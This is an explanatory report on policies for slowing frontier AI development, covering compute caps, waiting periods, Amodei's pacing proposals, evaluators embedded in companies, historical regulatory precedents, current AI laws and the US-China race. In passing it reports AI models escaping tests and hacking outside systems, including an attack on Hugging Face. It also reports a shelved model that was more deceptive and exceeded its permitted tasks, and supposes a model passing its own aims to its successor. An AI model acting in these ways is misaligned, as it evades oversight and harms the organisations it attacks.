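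The two approaches slow development at different stages. A fixed cap on compute takes effect at once, but most of the time it gains comes while models are still relatively weak. The older-model rule allows faster progress early and slower progress later, when models are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. In August the group recommended choosing one or the other. By late November, in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) thought caps were about as good as the older-model rule or slightly better, and that the best policy, leaving politics aside, would combine them.

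### A ceiling on risk

All these rules restrict speed as a proxy for danger. The group's most ambitious proposal would restrict danger directly. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company's activities in the coming period lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The regulator would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to keep its average below a limit.

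A limit on risk would give companies a reason to take precautions that a limit on speed doesn't reward. A company might choose a design that was ten times less efficient if it let people follow the model's reasoning. If the company caught a model trying to pass its own aims to its successor, it would have to withdraw that model under a risk limit, whereas a speed limit would only make the company proceed more slowly.

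The group's example shows how much danger a politically realistic limit might still permit. Suppose that at full speed it would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost all mental work, with a 75% chance of takeover along the way. The group supposes that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, it arrives at a limit of roughly 1% a month for each. Three companies over 17 months make 51 company-months, and the chance of at least one takeover is

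1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 0.40

By the same arithmetic, a 75% chance over 18 months is about 2.5% per company per month, so the limit would cut the monthly risk by around three-fifths.

A monthly limit does not cap the total risk, though, because the total also depends on how many months the period lasts. The group expects it to last about 17 months without regulation. If the rule stretched it to 30 months and each company stayed just under the limit, the total risk would rise to 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. Keeping it at 40% would require a monthly limit of less than 0.6%. A slower transition is safer only if the risk per month falls faster than the number of months grows.

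The group compares its threshold of one per cent a month with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limit on catastrophic failure, which is a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour. One per cent a month is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, or about 14,000 times the FAA limit, for an event that could permanently disempower or kill everyone. The group calls its threshold "enormously high" but thinks even this might be very hard to meet when models are changing so quickly.

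It would also be hard to measure, because assessors would need to agree on what counts as a takeover. A late marker, such as a billion deaths, might come long after governments had lost the power to intervene. An early one, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's data centre, is vaguer. Companies would press the assessors to be optimistic, and officials would have more discretion than under a compute cap.

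By the end of November, Westover had argued on the group's blog against using this approach for now. He calls it safety-case-based pacing. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing one for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so assessors would fall back on unprincipled judgements and companies would carry on with the assessors' approval.

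Even perfect assessments of each model would miss some dangers, such as the theft of a company's methods before it had built anything dangerous. Westover compares relying on these assessments to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. He would prefer an immediate rule that bars models less than six months old from AI research, while others develop a proper science of risk assessment.

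### Amodei's plan, from testing to a speed limit

Dario Amodei's proposals became stricter during 2026. In June, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the transparency laws Anthropic had supported until then were no longer enough. He proposed a system modelled on the FAA, in which a qualified outside body would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, subject to safeguards against political favouritism.

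This rule covered only release. In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that AI's growing role in building AI and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had convinced him that companies must slow down. He proposed three steps: putting outside evaluators in every frontier company, having companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian states.

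The third essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on November 30 and outlines a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports its five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test every frontier model. The government could block its release, its internal use or its training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
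3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" would impose a waiting period before a significantly more capable model could help to improve future ones.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei's idea for the last of these is to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Unlike the June plan, the November plan covers activity inside the company, so it could affect the speed of research.

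Amodei still rejects a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), who is otherwise critical, strongly agrees with him about the federal minimum and liability in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

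### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with roughly the access an employee has. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of both the training process and finished models. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommends similar steps for the rest of the industry.

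Evaluators let rivals believe a company's promise to slow down, though they don't slow development themselves. The compute caps, the older-model rule and the risk ceiling all rely on people with this sort of access.

How much assessors can find out depends on the access they are given. The AI Futures Project distinguishes between assessors who can send the company a set of questions, use an employee's laptop, work in the building, or measure the data centre's network traffic directly. An assessor with an employee's access could miss a computing job that a few executives have hidden. The group would add whistleblower protection and heavy penalties. It also suggests that AI systems could do some of the auditing, since a company could let one read confidential records and then wipe its memory.

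Letting evaluators see evidence doesn't make it public, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed. A law would have to specify whether evaluators report to the regulator, the public or only the company that gave them access.

### How much a speed limit would slow

Amodei suggests starting the waiting period at 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. He considers some use of AI in AI research harmless, and notes that companies have used models for years to filter data or make chips run more efficiently. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding.

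*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), from earlier in November, proposes a more detailed design. The developer would send an auditor a hash of the model, a short fingerprint computed from its exact parameters. It could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, which would start at 10 and might rise to 90. The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, for instance to let a corrected model deal with a harmful one.

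If the wait applied only to big improvements, a company could avoid it by making many small ones. To prevent this, annawang would compare each new version with the last one to complete its wait, so small improvements would soon add up to a big one. Training could continue during the wait, because banning it would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate what a wait would achieve. The table compares their results with the estimates for a compute cap and for Anthropic's own delay in pretraining.

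| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capability research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |
| 60 to 90 day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
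| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay in one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by more than 60 days because it applies to every generation of models. Each generation starts helping with research later, so the next one arrives later too. The effect is limited because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep using the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest. At METR's latest doubling time, a model's time horizon is about a third shorter than the newest model's if it is 60 days behind, and less than a tenth shorter if it is 14 days behind.

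In September Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. On these figures, his proposed wait would gain about a third of a year. At that rate, gaining a full year would take a wait of nearly six months. It would probably take longer, because the delay gained per day of waiting falls as the wait lengthens, from 2.6 days in the 14-day case to 2.1 in the 60-day case.

The estimates agree partly because they share a source, the AI Futures Project. Gould and Bostock used its model of AI progress, and Lifland is a member. His figures are medians of wide distributions, and he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The figures are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting dates, and a different model of how AI speeds up research could change them a lot.

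### What Anthropic has adopted

Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

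Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists further measures. Safety and security teams may use new models during the 14 days. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security work, on top of dozens already moved. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Amodei presents these steps as experiments, so the company can drop them.

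Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. They could both be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its commercial lead during the delay, but its researchers can keep improving their methods and use them when the run starts. For the same reason, Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait, if the company keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

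### Too weak, or too convenient for the leader

Many of the critics want a slowdown and think Amodei is asking for far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares him to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon who wants to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and the point of danger. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks.

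Lifland supports the evaluators, the testing and the power to block models, but would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which the United States can't achieve alone. His position is firmer than the one the AI Futures Project took in August, when its members disagreed about whether to start slowing aggressively immediately.

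Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing means, so supporters can claim benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver, and opponents can attack plans that nobody has proposed. He expects governments to try pacing eventually and worries that, without better designs, they will adopt a bad one.

Others suspect Amodei's motives. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for what Terry describes as his own proposed regulations. That understates his support, since the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the September plan, although Parekh notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. But we would also expect the largest companies to agree if the rules protected them, as David Sacks alleges in his charge of regulatory capture.

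The charge has some substance. Anthropic makes the highest-ranked public model, and if every company slows equally, the leader stays ahead. A rich company can also more easily afford tests, evaluators and strong security. Amodei writes that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example works better when it is in the lead. But his rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a small newcomer would be exempt until it caught up.

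Whether the leader gains also depends on how legislators define the models that have to wait. Anthropic's voluntary wait covers models that advance the frontier. A law with the same wording would bind the leader most, because a rival whose new model matched the best existing one could use it immediately. If the law compared each model with the same company's previous one, every company would have to wait and the leader would keep its advantage. A percentage cap on research compute would favour the companies with the most chips, since 15% of a large stock supports more research than 15% of a small one.

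## What regulation has done to the pace of technology so far

Governments have slowed technologies other than AI, sometimes by a lot. Economists have measured what happened to mobile apps, new medicines and nuclear power after rules became stricter. Human reproductive cloning seems never to have started. In the three measured cases, though, slower development was mostly a side effect of the rules, and other things changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown the rules caused.

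### Mobile apps and European privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. App developers had to get users' consent to keep processing their data, and risked a fine of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever was larger.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps by checking Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps fell by almost a million, or about 32%, by the end of 2018, and the flow of new apps fell by 47%. The team often discovered apps months after launch and so would have undercounted recent launches. To correct for this, they compared only apps discovered within the same time after launch. They also surveyed 650 German developers, of whom one in seven had removed an app because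 of GDPR's requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

Legislators wanted more privacy and did not intend to reduce the number of apps. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the loss was not mainly of apps that nobody would have used.

The study has no control group, because the GDPR covers anyone who handles Europeans' data and so affected apps everywhere. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think the study attributes to the law something Google did. In December 2017 Google announced a minimum technical standard for apps, and in 2018 it began its first large removal of outdated ones. Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps on one day in March, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, shrank by only about a tenth.

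This is a strong objection to the figure for apps that disappeared, but a weaker one to the figure for new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that launches also halved in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. However, launches had been falling in both stores since mid-2017. Developers may have held back because they knew the law was coming, but a maturing market would produce a similar decline. The law probably reduced the number of new apps, though perhaps by less than half.

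### New medicines after 1962

The American drug law of 1962 is a closer precedent for licensing AI models. Until then, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only that a new drug was safe. After thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, Congress also required proof that a drug worked, gave the FDA control over clinical trials, and removed the deadline for its decisions.

New chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient not sold before, fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) estimated how many would have appeared without the 1962 US drug law. Using data up to 1962, he fitted an equation that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It predicted about 41 a year for the period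 after 1962, and he attributed the whole shortfall, about 25 drugs a year, to the law.

His equation left out several other possible causes. Researchers might have been running out of easy discoveries, thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious, and better safety science might have made testing more expensive. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, used Britain as a control because all of these should have affected Britain too, but Britain didn't require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971.

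Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, a difference of about a factor of two. In their full analysis, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the law raised the cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, more than a third of the total increase. They chose their assumptions to make the estimate low. For example, they counted none of the British decline as an effect of regulation, although Britain had tightened its own safety rules in 1963. So Peltzman was probably wrong to blame the law for the whole decline, but it did slow the industry substantially.

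The FDA's own decisions also slowed, with the average time to approve a new drug rising from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. This delay was far longer than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for his speed limit, and Congress never chose its length.

Part of the fall in new drugs was intended, because Congress wanted to keep some drugs off the market. But the expert ratings that Peltzman collected suggest that fewer than one new drug in ten was ineffective, both before and after the law, so most of the missing drugs would probably have worked. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later study of the same trade-off, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits.

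An approval rule for AI could likewise delay useful models along with dangerous ones. But it might slow research less than drug approval does, because an AI company, unlike a drug company, can use its product in its own research while it waits for approval.

### Nuclear power

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collected the costs of 349 reactors in several countries. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* uses that work to examine American reactors that were under construction in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Their median cost was 2.8 times that of earlier plants, and they took 2.2 times as long to build. A chart in the version published by AEI, a Washington think tank, shows construction times of roughly 13 to 17 years for these plants. French costs rose much less, so the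 increase wasn't inherent to nuclear power.

Pielke argues that the best-documented cause is that regulators applied new safety requirements to half-built plants, which forced companies to redesign and rebuild them. His figures come from a dataset by Lovering and her co-authors, which Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) dispute in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. They accuse Lovering's team of using data selectively and object that its costs leave out interest. Leaving out interest would understate the cost of delay, since a company pays more interest the longer construction takes.

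In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues tried to separate the effect of safety rules from other causes of rising costs. They divided the cost of the containment building, the airtight structure around the reactor, into materials, labour and dimensions, and used engineering records to assign each change between 1976 and 2017 to a cause. The building's cost more than doubled over that period. About 30% of the increase came from safety inspectors and similar staff interrupting work on site, and about 30% from research and redesign, which had several aims including safety. The remaining 40% or so came from other falls in productivity, such as crews waiting for tools and materials.

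The categories overlap, because safety rules can also lower morale or complicate a design. The building is also only a few per cent of a plant's direct cost. Even so, the study gives little support to the view that safety regulation explains everything. Regulators wanted safer reactors, not fewer, though some campaigners for stricter rules did want fewer reactors.

If Pielke is right, the timing of a rule change matters a great deal. A frontier training run takes months, so the rules are less likely to change during one than during a decade of construction. Building a data centre takes longer than a training run, and a company that had borrowed heavily to build one would suffer more from a new rule.

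### A moratorium that held

In February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many people wanted to prevent anyone from cloning a human being. Britain's Royal Society, for instance, called for an international moratorium intended to stop the technology, as Mayor reported in *Royal Society calls for moratorium on human reproductive cloning*.

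Restraint on human reproductive cloning appears to have worked. Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, wrote that scientists had been able to clone human embryos for nearly seven years, but he knew of nobody who had made a cloned baby or apparently even tried. The technique wasn't available for the first sixteen years after Dolly, so restraint has been needed to prevent cloned babies only since about 2013.

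Law doesn't explain all of that restraint. Many countries never banned reproductive cloning, as Greely notes. Some US states did, but Congress couldn't agree whether to ban all cloning or only cloning to produce children, according to Progress Educational Trust's *The case against human cloning*. The practical obstacles were also large. José Cibelli, a cloning researcher, told Business Insider that an attempt would hurt either the baby or the woman carrying it. Researchers would also need many donated eggs and surrogate mothers. Meanwhile, other ways of producing stem cells made cloned embryos less useful for medicine.

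Cloning is therefore weak evidence that a moratorium could hold for AI. The cloning moratorium shows that restraint can last for years without a world government to enforce it, but few people had much reason to clone a baby. Scientists who did so would gain little except notoriety and would take a serious risk of harming a child, whereas a company that builds a better AI model can sell it to a billion people.

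### What the AI laws require

The European Union, California and New York have passed the main Western laws aimed specifically at frontier models. The table also includes the 2023 US executive order, which is no longer in force.

| Measure | Models covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models presumed to pose "systemic risk", above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
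| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with the most duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same thresholds as California's | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
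| US executive order of 2023 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Tell the government about training plans and the results of safety tests | None specified in the order |

A company that crosses any of these thresholds takes on extra duties, but it doesn't have to stop, wait or ask permission to train. The largest known training run used about 50 times the EU's threshold and five times California's.

The EU act is the strictest. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model, fine its developer, and restrict the model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold, which may happen before training ends. But the act exempts research and testing done before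 a model goes on the market. Under an ordinary reading, a company could train a model and use it for its own research for months without bringing it to the European market.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly a disclosure law. It requires the largest developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries could help a future regulator understand how companies use AI to build AI, though the state can't stop that work.

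The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further than California's by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But each developer would have written its own safety protocol, which would have given it considerable influence over what counted as unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that bring it much closer to California's law. The law takes effect in January 2027, so it can't have delayed anything yet.

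### How governments have enforced them

Europe's first major test came from the security incidents of 2026, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. In October, the Commission's AI Office asked both companies for more information, according to the Chinese news report *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (Yicai, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by December 6 the Commission was still assessing their replies and could open formal investigations that month.

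Lawyers dispute whether the act covers what happened (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*), and some think the research exemption protects this kind of testing. OpenAI's unreleased prototype is the hardest case for the Commission, because the company never intended to put it on the market. If the exemption covers such models, Europe's strongest AI law will have little power over the stage of development that matters most to people who want to slow AI. If the Commission wins, companies may have to test more carefully, which could take time, but they would still be free to train models.

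The Commission had not fined either company over these incidents by then. There seems to be no public record of a penalty under SB 53 either. Even the maximum fine of $1 million would be trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing power. The company might care more that a violation would embarrass it or help someone sue it.

The EU has delayed part of its AI Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The main duties had been due to begin in August 2026. The delay doesn't change the rules for frontier models, but it shows how commercial pressure can weaken a law after it passes and before it is enforced.

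### Washington's reporting rule and its replacement

The United States came closest to directly monitoring training under President Biden. His executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president power over industry. The order required companies training models above 10²⁶ FLOP to report their plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to disclose the clusters.

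President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. He could do so on his own because Biden had issued it without Congress. The order never limited anyone's training, but it would have given officials some of the information they need to run a compute cap or a speed limit.

The Trump administration's main alternative is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor check it too, and have an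 independent committee of its board oversee everyone involved.

The accord creates no legal duties, and none of its four layers imposes a waiting period or a limit on training. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

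The agreement's most useful feature for controlling the pace of AI is that its monitoring covers training, which California's and Europe's rules mostly don't cover. A company's board could stop a training run after a bad report from the auditor, but the company doesn't have to act on the report, and competitors have no guarantee that it will. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says legislators may eventually turn the measures into law.

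### Delays that companies chose

In mid-September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that the company leaders who had endorsed pacing had not named any upcoming model that would be delayed as a result. That changed within two weeks, but not because of a law.

Reuters (2026) reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

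OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited perhaps two to six weeks longer for a new flagship. OpenAI had already trained the model it shelved, so the decision delayed a release but not that training run. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing releases more generally. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run, by contrast, delays training.

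The clearest case of a government delaying frontier models is still the Trump administration's use of export controls in June 2026, which delayed only their release. Privacy regulators had delayed access to chatbots before that. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, and Google brought its Bard chatbot to the EU about four months after its American launch.

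It is harder to tell how much the threat of regulation influenced the companies' own decisions. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that thalidomide would have made drug companies more cautious in the 1960s even if the FDA had done nothing. The attack on Hugging Face could similarly have made OpenAI more cautious, because the company had its reputation to protect as well as regulators to satisfy. If so, some of the delay that people might credit to new AI laws would have happened anyway.

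Voluntary caution is also easy to reverse. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the White House signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A company may delay one model after a scandal, then ignore a warning about the next once attention fades. A law at least makes it harder for a company to change course quietly.

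### An effect that nobody has measured

No published study seems to have measured the effect of the EU AI Act, SB 53 or RAISE on how quickly companies develop frontier models. The laws are new, only a few companies build such models, and those companies disclose little about when they start and finish training. There is also no good comparison country, as Britain was in the 1960s, because the EU's rules cover any company that sells in Europe and developers generally build one model for the whole world.

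Researchers could measure delays in release by comparing the dates on which the same model became available in Europe and America. But a company can finish training on schedule and still release the model late in Europe. To find an effect on training, researchers would need companies' internal plans from before and after a law passed, or a rule that affected some developers much more than otherwise similar ones.

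METR estimates that AI progress sped up over the period in which the European and Californian laws took effect. This trend is only crude evidence of the laws' effect, since progress might have been even faster without them. But any slowing they caused was too small to prevent a large acceleration, which is unsurprising because none of them restricts the computing power or research behind AI development.

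The historical cases support the claim that regulation slows technology when complying is expensive relative to what a developer expects to earn, or when an official can withhold permission for a long time. For companies with billions of dollars to spend, current AI laws add little expense and give officials little power to delay them. A licensing rule or a cap on research compute would be a much greater burden, but no government has yet tried either on frontier AI and measured the result.

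### What Congress might do next

Congress has not passed a law that would fill this gap. Stanton reported that after the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats were considering greater oversight of AI. Committees can hold hearings and, with a majority, demand documents. These steps could produce evidence about how companies use AI for research, but they would not impose a waiting period.

A pacing law could take effect before Trump leaves office in January 2029 only if he accepted it or two-thirds of both chambers overrode his veto. He rejected a slowdown in September, and an override would need many Republicans to vote against him. Legislators might find it easier to agree to make the accord's audits compulsory, since six major companies have already accepted them and Trump signed the accord, but this would not necessarily slow AI development.

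Federal politicians could also weaken the rules that exist. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, Trump returned to the idea by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The first federal AI safety law could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now if it overrode state laws with a weak national standard, instead of setting the minimum that Amodei wants.

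## Whether rivals would undo one country's slowdown

An American pacing law would bind only American companies. According to the race objection, this makes it useless or worse, because if the United States slows down, China will carry on and take the lead. The world will be no safer, since somebody will still build the dangerous models. This was one of Trump's reasons for refusing a slowdown in September. The strength of the objection depends on how far ahead the United States is, how quickly China would catch up, and what people fear would happen then.

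### The size of the American lead

One way to measure the American lead is to find how much earlier an American model did as well as the best Chinese model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) made this comparison for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On December 3, 2026, the best of them was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on task length to estimate that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months.

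Other comparisons conflict on whether the gap is narrowing. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to about 3%, the lowest on record. In December, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng argued in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) that the United States was pulling away again. He cited an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, and no Chinese model made the top ten.

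Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the previous version. Qi thinks the revision exposed a weakness that older tests had missed. If he is right, the American lead is largest where it matters most here, in the long practical work that would help a company automate AI research.

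The AI Futures Project estimates the lead in raw capability at four to eight months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of task a model can do grows about two- to fivefold in four to eight months. But public scores cover only released models. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lead inside the companies could be longer.

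### If American companies stopped

A six-month American lead doesn't mean that China would need six months to close it. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that a pacing policy should depend on how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. It divides Chinese capability into a part that comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, espionage, staff who return from American companies, training tasks bought from American suppliers, and distillation of American models.

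A halt in the United States would reduce some of this help. In its August proposals, the AI Futures Project estimated that China would take about a year to catch up, because Chinese companies would have no better American models to distil from, fewer new American algorithms to use, and less worth stealing. If the lead is four to eight months, taking a year to close it would mean Chinese developers were moving at between a third and two-thirds of their present pace.

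*America First*, a blog post on the same question, points out that people who say China would overtake the United States sometimes also say that Chinese progress comes from copying American models. These claims are in tension, because if Chinese progress comes mostly from copying, slowing American companies might slow everyone, even without a treaty.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Measure each country's pace as a share of its pace today, and assume that at present the lead is steady. Then

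months until China draws level = lead ÷ (Chinese pace − American pace)

With a six-month lead, the results are:

| American pace | China keeps its present pace | China slows to three-quarters | China slows to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| Half the present pace | 12 months | 24 months | Never |
| Three-quarters of the present pace | 24 months | Never | Never |

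A complete halt would use up the lead within a year in every column. A partial slowdown could last much longer, and if Chinese developers depended heavily on American work, the United States might not lose its lead at all. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, which is shorter than any of these estimates of the lead. The race objection is therefore a serious argument against a long American pause, but not against a short waiting period.

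### What would make the estimate wrong

The estimate of a year is a judgement, and it would most obviously be wrong if Chinese progress is more homegrown than the AI Futures Project thinks. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US federal agencies accused six Chinese companies in September of training on American models, but that analysts said the gap had also narrowed because the companies had become more efficient. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* doubts that theft drives Chinese innovation. If American help matters little, China would catch up in roughly the length of the American lead. Scher and colleagues at MIRI are close to this view, and expect an American pause to gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company catches up.

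Chinese developers could also keep copying American models during a halt. American companies would stop training new models but keep selling the ones they have, and under the AI Futures Project's version of a pause, they could use their chips only to run those existing models. Chinese developers could go on distilling them, which means training their own models on the answers, until they had nearly matched them. Distillation would not help them go further, so China might catch up in less than a year and then find it hard to move ahead. American companies could make distillation harder by blocking customers who seem to be harvesting their models' answers.

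The Chinese government might see an American pause as an opportunity and give its best companies far more computing power. Those companies now have little by American standards. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Pooling chips would help a single Chinese company but wouldn't add to the country's total.

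The AI Futures Project replies that a domestic slowdown is reversible, so American companies could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. This is reassuring only if the US government would know about unreleased Chinese models early enough to respond, because a company that had stopped training for months couldn't produce a new frontier model immediately.

### Whether the world would be no safer

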